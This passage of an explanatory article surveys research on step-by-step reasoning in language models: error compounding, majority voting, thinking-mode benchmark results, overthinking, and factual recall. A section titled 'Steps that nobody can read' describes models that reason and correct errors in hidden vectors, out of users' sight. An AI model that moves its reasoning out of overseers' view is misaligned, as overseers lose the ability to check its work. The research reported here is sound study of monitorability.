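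In practice, none of the formula's assumptions can be relied on. Sinha and colleagues show that the error rate isn't constant. They asked models to keep a running total over many turns of a conversation and planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. Non-thinking models made new mistakes more often when more of the earlier totals were wrong, so models can do worse on long tasks than the formula predicts. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were not affected, perhaps because they worked out each turn without referring back to earlier answers. But the test only covers errors in previous turns, so a model might still be misled by an error in its current reasoning trace.

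A model can also reach the right answer without getting every step right. *Faith and Fate* (2023) examined the written working of GPT models that multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers. Of the right final answers, 82.3 percent came with at least one error in the working. This tolerance for errors helps accuracy, but it makes it harder for users to judge an answer by its steps. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context, and that reliability depends on a small number of decisions. If so, counting every token as a step greatly overstates the risk of error in long outputs.

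The biggest question is whether a model can recover from mistakes. *Faith and Fate* also analyses a chain that, at each step, goes wrong with probability ε or, if already wrong, recovers with probability at most *c*. The upper limit on the success rate then levels off at *c*/(*c* + ε) instead of falling to zero. If ε is 1 percent and *c* is 4 percent, this limit is 80 percent, however long the chain. The paper assumes that *c* is much smaller than ε, because recovery there happens only by luck. A model that has learned to check its work could do much better.

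Evidence that later steps correct earlier mistakes is mixed. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models' final accuracy was 40 percent lower on average when the first step of the trace pointed to a wrong answer. Hard questions can cause both wrong first steps and wrong final answers, but the drop was still 33 percent among the easiest questions, so the models often failed to recover from a bad start. Checking can also make answers worse. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five non-thinking models reviewed their own answers, making 342 worse and 233 better. The example of catching 80 percent of slips assumes that the model never changes a step that was already right.

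### Voting over several chains

Another way to deal with errors is to have the model write several chains for the same question and take the most common final answer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this method, called *self-consistency*, typically improved on a single chain by 10 to 20 percentage points in tests of models such as GPT-3.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chain is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The probability that at least three out of five chains are right is

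10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68

If independent chains are each right with probability 0.6, a majority vote over 101 of them is right about 98 percent of the time. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model is already more likely to give, so it lowers accuracy if each chain is right with probability 0.4. Accuracy then falls to 32 percent with five votes and about 2 percent with 101.

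A good average score doesn't guarantee that voting will help, because the effect of voting depends on how often the model answers each question correctly. If a model is right 90 percent of the time on half of the questions and 30 percent of the time on the other half, its average is 60 percent. Taking the majority of five answers raises accuracy to 99 percent on the first half but lowers it to 16 percent on the second, so the average falls slightly, to 58 percent.

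When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are spread out. Suppose the 100-step chain that succeeds 37 percent of the time adds up a long list of numbers. If slips in different places lead to different totals, the wrong chains rarely agree. At least two out of five chains then agree on the right total about 60 percent of the time, and with 25 chains they nearly always do. Voting works badly when a question has one tempting wrong answer, such as 10 cents in the bat-and-ball puzzle, because the wrong chains agree.

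The independence of the chains is also doubtful, since they all come from the same model. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that voting helps so much because errors differ from one sample to the next. But Sinha and colleagues found that voting only slightly increased the length of the tasks their models could carry out. Voting can't replace written steps either, because the limit from He and colleagues applies to any procedure that runs the model a fixed number of times, including a vote among five direct answers.

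### Steps that nobody can read

The benefit of writing steps described so far comes from the extra computation, which doesn't have to be readable. The simplest demonstration uses *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots. According to *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025), Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that transformers with suitable training can solve problems using meaningless filler in place of a chain of thought.

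Dots help because each one gives the network another position at which to compute. If a task involves testing many combinations of numbers, different positions can test different combinations at the same time. But the dots are the same whatever the network computes, so they can't carry a result from one pass to the next. According to He and colleagues, filler helps only with work that the network can do in parallel, which excludes the seating puzzle. Amiri and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, solving parity with dots would require the number of dots to grow faster than any power of the input length.

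Jang and colleagues added filler tokens to the prompts of models not trained to use them. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by up to 12.4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but larger models gained much less. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy nearly always fell to between 20 and 30 percent, close to guessing among four options. Some of a small model's gain from a longer text may therefore be unrelated to the text's content, though this is unlikely to explain much of the gain in large reasoning models.

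Reasoning in hidden vectors goes further, because it can add serial steps without any text. At the end of a pass, a model normally turns a long list of internal numbers into a single token. Coconut, a method developed by Hao and colleagues, feeds the list back into the model instead. According to an analysis by He and colleagues, a fixed number of these hidden steps has the same limits as a direct answer. If the number grows with the problem, hidden steps can do the same job as a written chain.

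A model can even correct its errors without writing "Wait" or "Hold on" where a user would see it. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that computes in hidden states instead of written steps. During training, the researchers randomly corrupted some of these states, so the model had to learn to detect and fix wrong values before continuing.

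Feng and colleagues' constructions show that steps in readable notation can be enough to solve a hard problem, but not that the steps have to be readable. He and colleagues state that their theorems don't require a chain to be readable or faithful.

### From capacity to use

A trained model may not use the capacity that these theorems describe. For example, when Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to count the 1s in a string one at a time, it often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total. The procedure is simple, and the model apparently counts reliably when it reasons internally. *Faith and Fate* reports that GPT-3, after training on worked solutions, was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones.

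He and colleagues worded their rearrangement puzzle as a series of rotations of an object and gave it to Qwen3-32B. Eight short written steps would solve a problem with eight rotations. The model got 62 percent of problems right with four rotations and 29 percent with eight. Both results are far better than guessing among 60 options, but well short of what theory allows.

He and colleagues also show that a checker that runs in a single pass can verify a chain only if each step takes little work to derive from the question and a few earlier steps. The seating table meets this condition. If a trace instead jumped from the starting order to the order after 100 swaps, the checker would have to solve the problem itself. A person isn't limited to one pass, but would have to do the same missing work by hand. We can't learn from a theorem whether trained models keep the gaps between steps small,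 or whether people would check the lines if the models did.

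## Accuracy on benchmarks with and without reasoning

Before reasoning models existed, evidence on when written steps help came mainly from prompting models to write them. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Zayne Sprague and colleagues (2024) combined results from more than 100 papers and tested 14 models themselves on 20 sets of questions. In the published results, a chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as rearranging letters, 12.3 points on maths and 6.9 points on logic. It made little difference on other tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95 percent of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

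Most of those models were not trained to reason at length, so their steps were short. A model with a thinking mode allows a closer comparison, because researchers can give it the same question with thinking on and off. The results from 2026 broadly fit the pattern Sprague and colleagues found, but thinking now also helps with some tasks outside maths and logic, and it sometimes lowers accuracy.

### What a model does with thinking turned off

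A model with thinking turned off may still write out steps in its answer. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on the competition problems in MATH-500. The model wrote an average of 8,003 tokens per problem in thinking mode and 1,664 in non-thinking mode, which is still more than enough to include written steps.

Qwen3.5-27B does far worse when it has to answer without reasoning steps. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) found in *Post-Reasoning* that it then got 46.7 percent right on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 20.3 percent on the AMC 12, an American high-school math contest.

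Olmo-3-7B, a much smaller model, comes in an ordinary version and a version trained for reasoning. According to Rodionov and colleagues, the ordinary version solved 91.2 percent of MATH-500 with responses averaging 925 tokens, while the reasoning version solved 95.2 percent with 3,664 reasoning tokens. The reasoning version therefore used about four times as many tokens and made about 45 percent fewer errors. Comparing this with the previous result gives only a rough guide because the tests and models differ, but it suggests that most of the benefit in routine maths comes from writing any steps at all. Thinking mode will therefore show a much larger gain over bare answers than over answers that work through the problem.

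The wording of the prompt also matters. When Sin and colleagues told models to answer first and then justify the answer, accuracy rose in 83 percent of their comparisons on ten open models. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, went from 19.8 to 28.7 percent on the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils. The justification can't have helped the model work out the answer, because the model had already given the answer. Most of the gains were only a few points, but if a benchmark changes the prompt along with the reasoning mode, readers could mistake a gain of that size for an effect of reasoning.

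### The same model in both modes

Some of the largest gains from reasoning are in counting. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered up to 20 short records through a long text and asked how many there were. They compared twelve thinking and non-thinking pairs, ten of which were a single model in two modes. In non-thinking mode, the model had to give the total immediately. With a text of only 1,000 tokens, median accuracy without thinking was 100 percent for 3 records, 30 percent for 10 and zero for 20. Averaged over all counts and text lengths, thinking raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

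Shan and colleagues also examined how two of the models counted the records. Without thinking, the models drew on all the records at once to produce the total, and their internal states for neighbouring counts overlapped. With thinking, they listed the records one by one, and their attention went mostly to the next record each time. Theory predicts that written steps will help with this kind of task.

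Thinking helps less when each record is hard to find. With five records in a text of 1,000 tokens, thinking raised the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-4-E4B from 37 to 100 percent, but in a text of 20,000 tokens, only from 33 to 43 percent. Errors compound here too, so a model that misses one record in ten would find all five only 59 percent of the time.

Results on eye charts were much less consistent. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested four consumer chat products on uploaded charts in which the letter E points left, right, up or down. In thinking mode, Grok and Gemini improved greatly, Claude improved slightly (from 76.3 to 78.9 percent) and GPT got worse. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) tested whether thinking helps models label the sentiment of a text when there are 2, 5 or 27 possible labels.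 The table shows results from both papers. The eye-chart scores are percentages of symbols read correctly, and the sentiment scores are F1 scores out of 100, which account for both missed and false labels.

| Task | Model or product | Without thinking | With thinking | Time with thinking, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye charts | Grok | 64.1 | 96.6 | 10.6 |
| Eye charts | Gemini | 43.0 | 64.4 | 4.2 |
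| Eye charts | GPT | 97.0 | 93.3 | 1.5 |
| Film reviews, 2 labels | Qwen3-32B | 98.2 | 98.6 | 3.9 |
| Film reviews, 2 labels | Magistral-24B | 94.8 | 96.9 | 12.2 |
| Product reviews, 5 labels | Qwen3-32B | 75.7 | 74.9 | 2.4 |
| Product reviews, 5 labels | Magistral-24B | 66.1 | 78.3 | 20.0 |
| Online comments, 27 emotions | Qwen3-32B | 34.7 | 41.6 | 6.2 |
| Online comments, 27 emotions | Magistral-24B | 22.0 | 38.0 | 25.7 |

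Grok took 85 seconds per chart in its slower mode and 8 in its fast mode. GPT took 70 seconds even in its fast mode, so it may already have been doing a lot of processing there. It is also unclear whether each chat product uses the same underlying model in both modes, and Wasif and colleagues didn't always record the exact version. These results show what a user can expect from switching modes, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of the reasoning trace itself.

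The errors on the eye charts help explain the differences. In fast mode, 73 percent of Grok's wrong answers were "right", the direction in which a normal E points. Thinking largely corrected this. On the chart where all the letters pointed up, Claude in fast mode misread every symbol, mostly as pointing down. Thinking raised its accuracy on that chart only to 35 percent. GPT's extra errors in thinking mode came mainly from the easiest chart, where the letters pointed right and it sometimes answered "up".

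Huang and Wang compared seven models on sentiment classification with and without thinking, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with the number of examples that worked best for each mode. Models scored higher with thinking in 9 of the 14 comparisons with two labels, 6 of 14 with five labels and 12 of 14 with 27 labels. The differences on film reviews were mostly under one point. Adding examples was often a way to improve scores that took less computation. On the 27 emotions, examples raised Magistral-24B's score without thinking from 22.0 to 35.0, close to the 38.0 it reached by thinking without examples.

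Huang and Wang also report that reasoning lowered the score on film reviews by as much as 19.9 points, but that figure comes from comparing two different models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. With examples in the prompt, both scored 99.3. When the same model was tested with and without reasoning, reasoning lowered the score on film reviews by at most 2.2 points.

### Right answers that turn wrong

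A small difference in accuracy can hide many changed answers. If thinking corrects *a* answers and spoils *b* out of *n*, accuracy changes by (*a* − *b*)/*n*. A model that corrects 50 answers and spoils 45 therefore gains as much accuracy as one that corrects five and spoils none. The difference matters to users because the first model will often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested spelling-level tasks, including whether a string of letters is a palindrome. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B got 95.2 percent of 800 strings right without thinking and 88.6 percent with it. The reported statistics imply that thinking made 55 right answers wrong and corrected 2 wrong ones. Nearly all the new errors were palindromes that the model failed to recognise.

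With no examples in the prompt, thinking instead raised accuracy from 91.9 to 95.5 percent. The examples showed each question followed by only an answer, which may have encouraged the model to stop checking early, although Larni and colleagues did not test this. When the task was to count the letters in a string, thinking helped even with four examples, raising accuracy from 98 to 100 percent. Larni and colleagues also found no difference between the modes for Gemma4-31B, but their records show zero thinking tokens for it. Either the model never reasoned or the software failed to count the tokens, so this result is weak evidence on whether thinking helps.

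Results are more mixed for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three benchmarks. In one, HiToM, characters move an object and leave the room at different times. At level 0, the model must say where the object really is. At level 1, it must say where one character thinks the object is, and by level 4 the question nests four beliefs, such as where Ann thinks Bob thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks the object is.

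Each level has 240 questions. From the accuracies and overlaps that Gong and colleagues report for Qwen3-32B, we can work out how many answers thinking changed:

| Level | Right in both modes | Right only with thinking | Right only without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 233 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 135 | 51 | 16 |
| 2 | 87 | 57 | 44 |
| 4 | 58 | 49 | 39 |

At level 4, thinking raised accuracy by only about 4 points, from 40.4 to 44.6 percent, but it changed whether the answer was right on 88 of the 240 questions. With thinking, the model missed 39 of the 97 questions it answered correctly without thinking. Using whichever mode succeeds on each question would give 146 correct answers, compared with 107 for thinking alone, but nobody has shown how to make that choice reliably in advance.

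Across all levels, thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score on HiToM from 58.6 to 68.0 percent but lowered the smaller Qwen3-8B's from 55.8 to 48.1 percent. With thinking, both models scored lower on ToMATO, a benchmark of conversations, and higher on ToMBench, which covers a wider range of mental states.

Some of these losses may come from the test settings. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens where they could, which is short for a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about the length of 2,048 tokens of English, so the cap may have cut off many answers before the model finished. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and forced it to answer, it scored 70.6 percent, far more than in either of its normal modes. They attribute this to thinking less, but ensuring that the model answers at all would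 have the same effect.

In both this test and the palindrome test, the model also chose its most probable token every time. Qwen3's developers advise against that setting in thinking mode because it can make the model repeat itself endlessly. The spoiled answers did occur under these settings, but users may see fewer of them.

### Which tasks gain

Step-by-step reasoning helps most when the answer depends on intermediate results that the model can write down and use, as in maths, counting or tracking an object through a story. It helps least when the model can already answer correctly without it. For example, almost any model can tell that a film review is positive. Qwen3-32B scores 98.2 percent on film reviews, so its score could fall a lot but can rise by less than two points.

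The results on emotions show that the benefit extends beyond maths and logic. Comparing similar labels in turn, such as disappointment and sadness, seems to help even though it involves no calculation. Thinking also helps when a model's first response follows a habit that the written steps can override, as with Grok's preference for "right". When the first response is already good, as with GPT on the same charts, the extra steps can lead the model to abandon it.

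Results on logic problems can differ from results on math problems. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared small models trained for reasoning with ordinary ones. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labeled flaws in each response, and the study measured how often a response with at least one flaw still ended in the right answer. On MATH-500, this was 40.8 percent for the reasoning models and 17.8 percent for the ordinary ones. On LogiQA2, a set of questions from logic exams, it was 11.1 percent for the reasoning models and 24.5 percent for the ordinary ones. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that LogiQA2 rewards quick recognition of a familiar logical form.

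Their measure is hard to interpret, though. One of the listed flaws is the "lucky guess", a right answer with wrong reasoning, which by definition always counts as a recovery. The ordinary models may have recovered more often on LogiQA2 simply because they guessed well. The measure also leaves out every response without a flaw, so it can't show which group was more accurate overall.

### Three ways to study length

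Researchers test whether longer reasoning is better in three ways, each of which measures something different. They can change how much reasoning one model is allowed, compare one model's long and short traces without controlling their length, or compare models that typically write traces of different lengths.

**Changing the budget** comes closest to an experiment, because the model and the questions stay the same. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it published a chart in which accuracy on the AIME maths contest rose in roughly a straight line as test-time compute grew on a logarithmic scale. As a formula,

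accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* log₂(tokens)

so each doubling of the tokens adds about *b* points. If *b* is 5, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds 5 points, and so does going from 16,000 to 32,000. The second gain costs 16 times as many extra tokens as the first. The line also has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

In *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) extended a model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50 to 57 percent, then levelled off as they extended the reasoning further. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the gain is two more correct answers.

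The gain also depends on the type of question. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MMR-Life*, asked models about sets of everyday photographs and gave them a minimal, medium or high thinking budget. More thinking clearly helped with analogies but not with inductive questions, in which the model must find the general rule behind several examples.

**Comparing traces of different lengths** is easier, because it needs no control over the model, but it mixes up the effects of length and difficulty. Hard questions lead to both long traces and wrong answers. In HiToM, for example, DeepSeek-R1's long wrong answers came mostly from the higher levels. Someone who pooled all the levels would find that long traces are usually wrong, even if thinking longer had helped on every question.

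Comparing many traces for a single question removes the differences between questions, but long traces can still be less accurate for reasons other than their length. A model may write a long trace because it took a wrong turn early in that attempt. Suppose that in 70 of 100 attempts, a model finds a good method at once, writes 1,000 tokens and is right 95 percent of the time. In the other 30, it starts badly, writes 5,000 tokens and is right half the time. If stopping those 30 attempts at 1,000 tokens would leave only 10 percent of them right, the extra thinking raised overall accuracy from about 70 to 82 percent, even though the long traces were much less accurate than the short ones.

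Michael Hassid and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Overthink It* that the shortest of several traces for the same question was up to 34.5 percent more accurate than the longest. This supports running several attempts at once and using the ones that finish first, but it doesn't show that shortening a particular trace would improve it. A long trace can be a useful warning sign of an error, whether or not its length caused the error.

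**Comparing models** is the weakest way to isolate the effect of response length. Li and colleagues plotted 14 models on their photograph questions and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of response length. But the models also differed in size, training data and developer, so the plot doesn't show what would happen if any one of them thought for longer. Some of the open models wrote long responses and still scored poorly. On average, the open thinking models scored 27.2 percent and the open non-thinking ones 29.0 percent, while the closed thinking models generally beat the closed non-thinking ones.

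### When more thinking makes answers worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, 2025) looked for tasks where accuracy falls as the reasoning budget rises. In one task, the model had to count a couple of objects, such as an apple and an orange, while the prompt also contained irrelevant probabilities or code. Claude models became more distracted by the extra material as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models were less distracted but tended to apply the solution to a famous problem when the question only resembled it.

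In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some models gave less weight to hours of study, the most useful predictor, and more to plausible but weaker ones such as sleep and stress. Giving the models a few examples largely corrected this. Longer reasoning also made it harder for models to stay focused on logic puzzles with many linked clues.

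This is better evidence of harm than a comparison of long and short traces, because the researchers changed the budget themselves. However, they designed or chose the tasks to expose failures, so the results show that more thinking can hurt but don't measure how often it does in ordinary use.

Gong and colleagues report a similar drop on HiToM, a benchmark that was not designed to produce one. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 percent at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3 percent at its highest. On the two easier theory-of-mind benchmarks, effort made almost no difference. If the cap of 2,048 tokens applied to o3 as well, it would have cut off more answers at higher effort, so the experiment needs repeating with a larger cap.

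Researchers use the word *overthinking* both for reasoning that changes a right answer to a wrong one and for reasoning that only wastes tokens. Xingyu Chen and colleagues (2024) give a well-known example of waste in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, where the model QwQ-32B-Preview produced 13 solutions to the sum in the title.

It is hard to tell how much of a normal trace is waste, because the same habits that waste tokens on easy questions catch errors on hard ones. Rodionov and colleagues found an accidental way to shorten traces. They gave models the same problem alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after another problem in the same conversation, or together with a second problem. The models nearly always reasoned less when the problem wasn't alone, by as much as 74 percent. Here are three of their results, two from the science test GPQA Diamond and one from a set of olympiad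 maths problems:

| Model, test and added material | Accuracy alone | Tokens alone | Accuracy with added material | Tokens with added material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, science, earlier problem | 89.6 | 12,927 | 88.7 | 3,334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, science, Shakespeare | 78.3 | 10,762 | 57.6 | 3,711 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, olympiad maths, Shakespeare | 74.5 | 28,771 | 67.8 | 16,415 |

Gemini lost less than one point while using about a quarter of the tokens, so most of its reasoning on this test was apparently unnecessary. gpt-oss-120b lost over 20 points, but the added text may also have harmed accuracy directly, so we can't attribute the whole loss to shorter reasoning.

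The cuts mostly affected checking. When Qwen3-32B solved MATH-500 problems after the Shakespeare passage, its traces became 12 percent shorter before the first candidate answer and 36 percent shorter after it. In a separate test of two models on olympiad problems, Rodionov and colleagues found that accuracy fell little on easy problems and that most of the drop came from medium and hard ones.

Nyandwi and colleagues offer some evidence that correcting earlier steps is worth the extra tokens. They had Qwen3-4B solve each of 250 maths problems eight times. In thinking mode, attempts in which the model corrected itself were on average 27 points more accurate than attempts at the same problem in which it didn't. Expressing uncertainty made no difference. The researchers didn't control when the model corrected itself, so this is a correlation, but it runs against the common account that models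 start out right and then reason their way to a wrong answer.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known claim that reasoning models break down on hard problems comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could gradually increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

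On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the models with thinking were clearly more accurate. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, even though they had tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't prevent the failure. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have a basic limit in carrying out exact procedures.

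Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. One of its two objections is that the larger puzzles needed more output than the test allowed. A tower of *N* disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767. If writing a move takes about ten tokens, 15 disks need over 300,000 tokens, and the Apple test allowed 64,000. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they could write it.

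The other objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain rules. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle is impossible. The Apple test counted every such case as a failure, so its results on those cases aren't evidence that the models reason badly.

The limit on output length explains the failures at 15 disks but not those on smaller towers. Eight disks take 255 moves, or roughly 2,500 tokens, and models already struggled at around that size. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests and let the model solve the tower a few moves at a time, so that the limit didn't matter. It still struggled at around eight disks. On River Crossing, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers removed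 the impossible cases.

A small, constant error rate per move can also produce the sudden fall to zero, because the Apple test counted a tower as solved only if every move was right. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time will solve a tower of 8 disks 77 percent of the time, 10 disks 36 percent of the time and 15 disks practically never.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model with no thinking mode, to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A program prompted the model for one move at a time, supplied the strategy in the prompt and took votes among repeated answers. The result shows that a model can carry out a long procedure when something outside it keeps errors from building up, but not that it could plan the solution or write it out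 alone.

Newer models can also do more in a single response. In the addition test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 completed about as many steps as solving an 11-disk tower takes, though adding numbers isn't the same as solving the puzzle. On the whole, the Apple results are still a sound description of how models from early 2025 handled long, exact procedures without tools, but they don't establish a general limit on reasoning. The finding that thinking adds nothing on the easiest puzzles has held up better, and it matches the results on film reviews.

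### Where the best models stand in late 2026

FrontierMath is a set of original problems written by research mathematicians, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. When the research group Epoch AI released it in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2 percent. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 94 percent by September 2026. The best models all reason at length before answering, and their makers often cite such scores as proof that reasoning works.

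The rise from 2 to 94 percent can't show this by itself, because developers also made other changes over those two years. They trained models on more and better data, used far more reinforcement learning and improved how well models use tools. Models taking FrontierMath can write and run code, which carries out some of the steps that would otherwise have to be in the trace. A high score also doesn't show how much computation each answer took, unless the developer reports the number of tokens used.

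Nevertheless, written reasoning probably accounts for a large part of such scores. Qwen3.5-27B scored 20.3 percent on a high-school contest when it had to answer at once, and 74.5 percent on much harder olympiad problems when it could write nearly 29,000 tokens on each. The two tests differ, but the greater difficulty of the olympiad problems should make the gap smaller.

Running a top model on FrontierMath with thinking turned off would be a more direct test, though the result would depend on whether the model could still write out steps in its answer. It would also show only how much that model relies on its reasoning trace, because a model trained with the same effort to answer directly might score higher without one.

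## Factual errors, confidence and declining to answer

We should expect reasoning to help less with factual questions than with maths problems, because a maths problem usually contains everything needed to solve it. A model cannot work out who received a particular award in 2010 from the question alone. Unless it can search, it has to rely on what it learned in training. Reasoning could even do harm, since a longer trace gives the model more room to justify a guess.

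### Recalling a fact or inventing one

Some factual errors happen because the model never learned the fact, and others because it fails to recall one it did learn. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the two separately with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club.

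Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. With thinking, models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. Testing on facts from Wikipedia favours the models, because developers nearly always train on it. More obscure facts are more likely to be missing altogether.

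Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why written steps help a model recall facts. They replaced the reasoning traces of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions, was 26.2 percent with these empty traces and 20.6 percent with thinking off, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation, as with filler tokens. Repeating the words for more than about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

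The other reason is that traces bring up related facts, which help the model recall the answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking, measured by whether at least one of several attempts was right. But the model can invent these facts. The researchers checked the facts in each trace against web searches and found that traces containing false ones were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

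*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall. It adds that reasoning is useful here if it helps the model recall a fact, even if it isn't deductive or readable. This limits what a reader can check. For example, listing true facts about a scientist's career may help a model recall the right date for an award without giving the reader any reason to believe that date.

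If a model has no information about the answer, more thinking can't supply it. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove this using information theory. If *I* is the information that the trained model holds about the answer and there are *m* equally likely candidates, then however long the model thinks,

P(no right answer) ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*

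For a birthday with 365 possible dates and no information about which is correct, the bound is 88 percent. This bound is loose, since blind guessing fails 99.7 percent of the time. The theorem does not quantify how much information a real model holds, so it is compatible with the large gains in recall that Calderon and colleagues found.

### Two ways to count wrong answers

Researchers use "hallucination rate" for at least two different measures. Suppose a model gets *r* questions right and *w* wrong, and declines *d*. One measure is the share of all questions that it gets wrong, *w*/(*r* + *w* + *d*). The other leaves out the right answers and gives the share of the remaining questions on which the model guessed instead of declining, *w*/(*w* + *d*). They can rank two models in opposite orders:

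| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 12% | 60% |
| Model B | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20% | 29% |

Model A gives fewer wrong answers than Model B, both in total and as a share of the answers it gives (13 percent compared with 40 percent). But when Model A doesn't have the right answer, it usually guesses, while Model B usually declines. A user would be better off with Model A for a typical mix of questions, though Model B is safer for questions that neither model can answer.

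### Turning thinking on and thinking for longer

Zhao and colleagues tested both changes and got different results. The table shows what happened when they turned thinking on, as percentages of all questions. SimpleQA asks for single facts, while FRAMES asks questions that combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

| Model and test | Off: right | Off: wrong | Off: declined | On: right | On: wrong | On: declined |
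|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 20.1 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 41.4 | 14.9 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | 15.0 | 82.4 | 2.6 | 22.1 | 40.6 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 12.6 | 29.1 | 58.3 | 22.4 | 48.1 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 3.8 | 77.1 | 19.1 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 14.6 | 10.4 | 75.0 | 64.9 | 15.4 | 19.7 |

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones on SimpleQA. Qwen3-8B got no more answers right but declined to answer far more often, which is still an improvement for users. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points, but its rate of wrong answers rose by 19 points.

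GPT-5's results on FRAMES look good or bad depending on the measure. Wrong answers rose from 10.4 to 15.4 percent of all questions, and from 12 to 44 percent of the questions it didn't answer correctly. But the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 42 to 19 percent, because it answered many more questions correctly.

Once thinking was on, more of it left accuracy mostly flat across 14 models and three tests. o4-mini's accuracy, for instance, barely changed when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. With more thinking, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, but fell for Grok-3 mini and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

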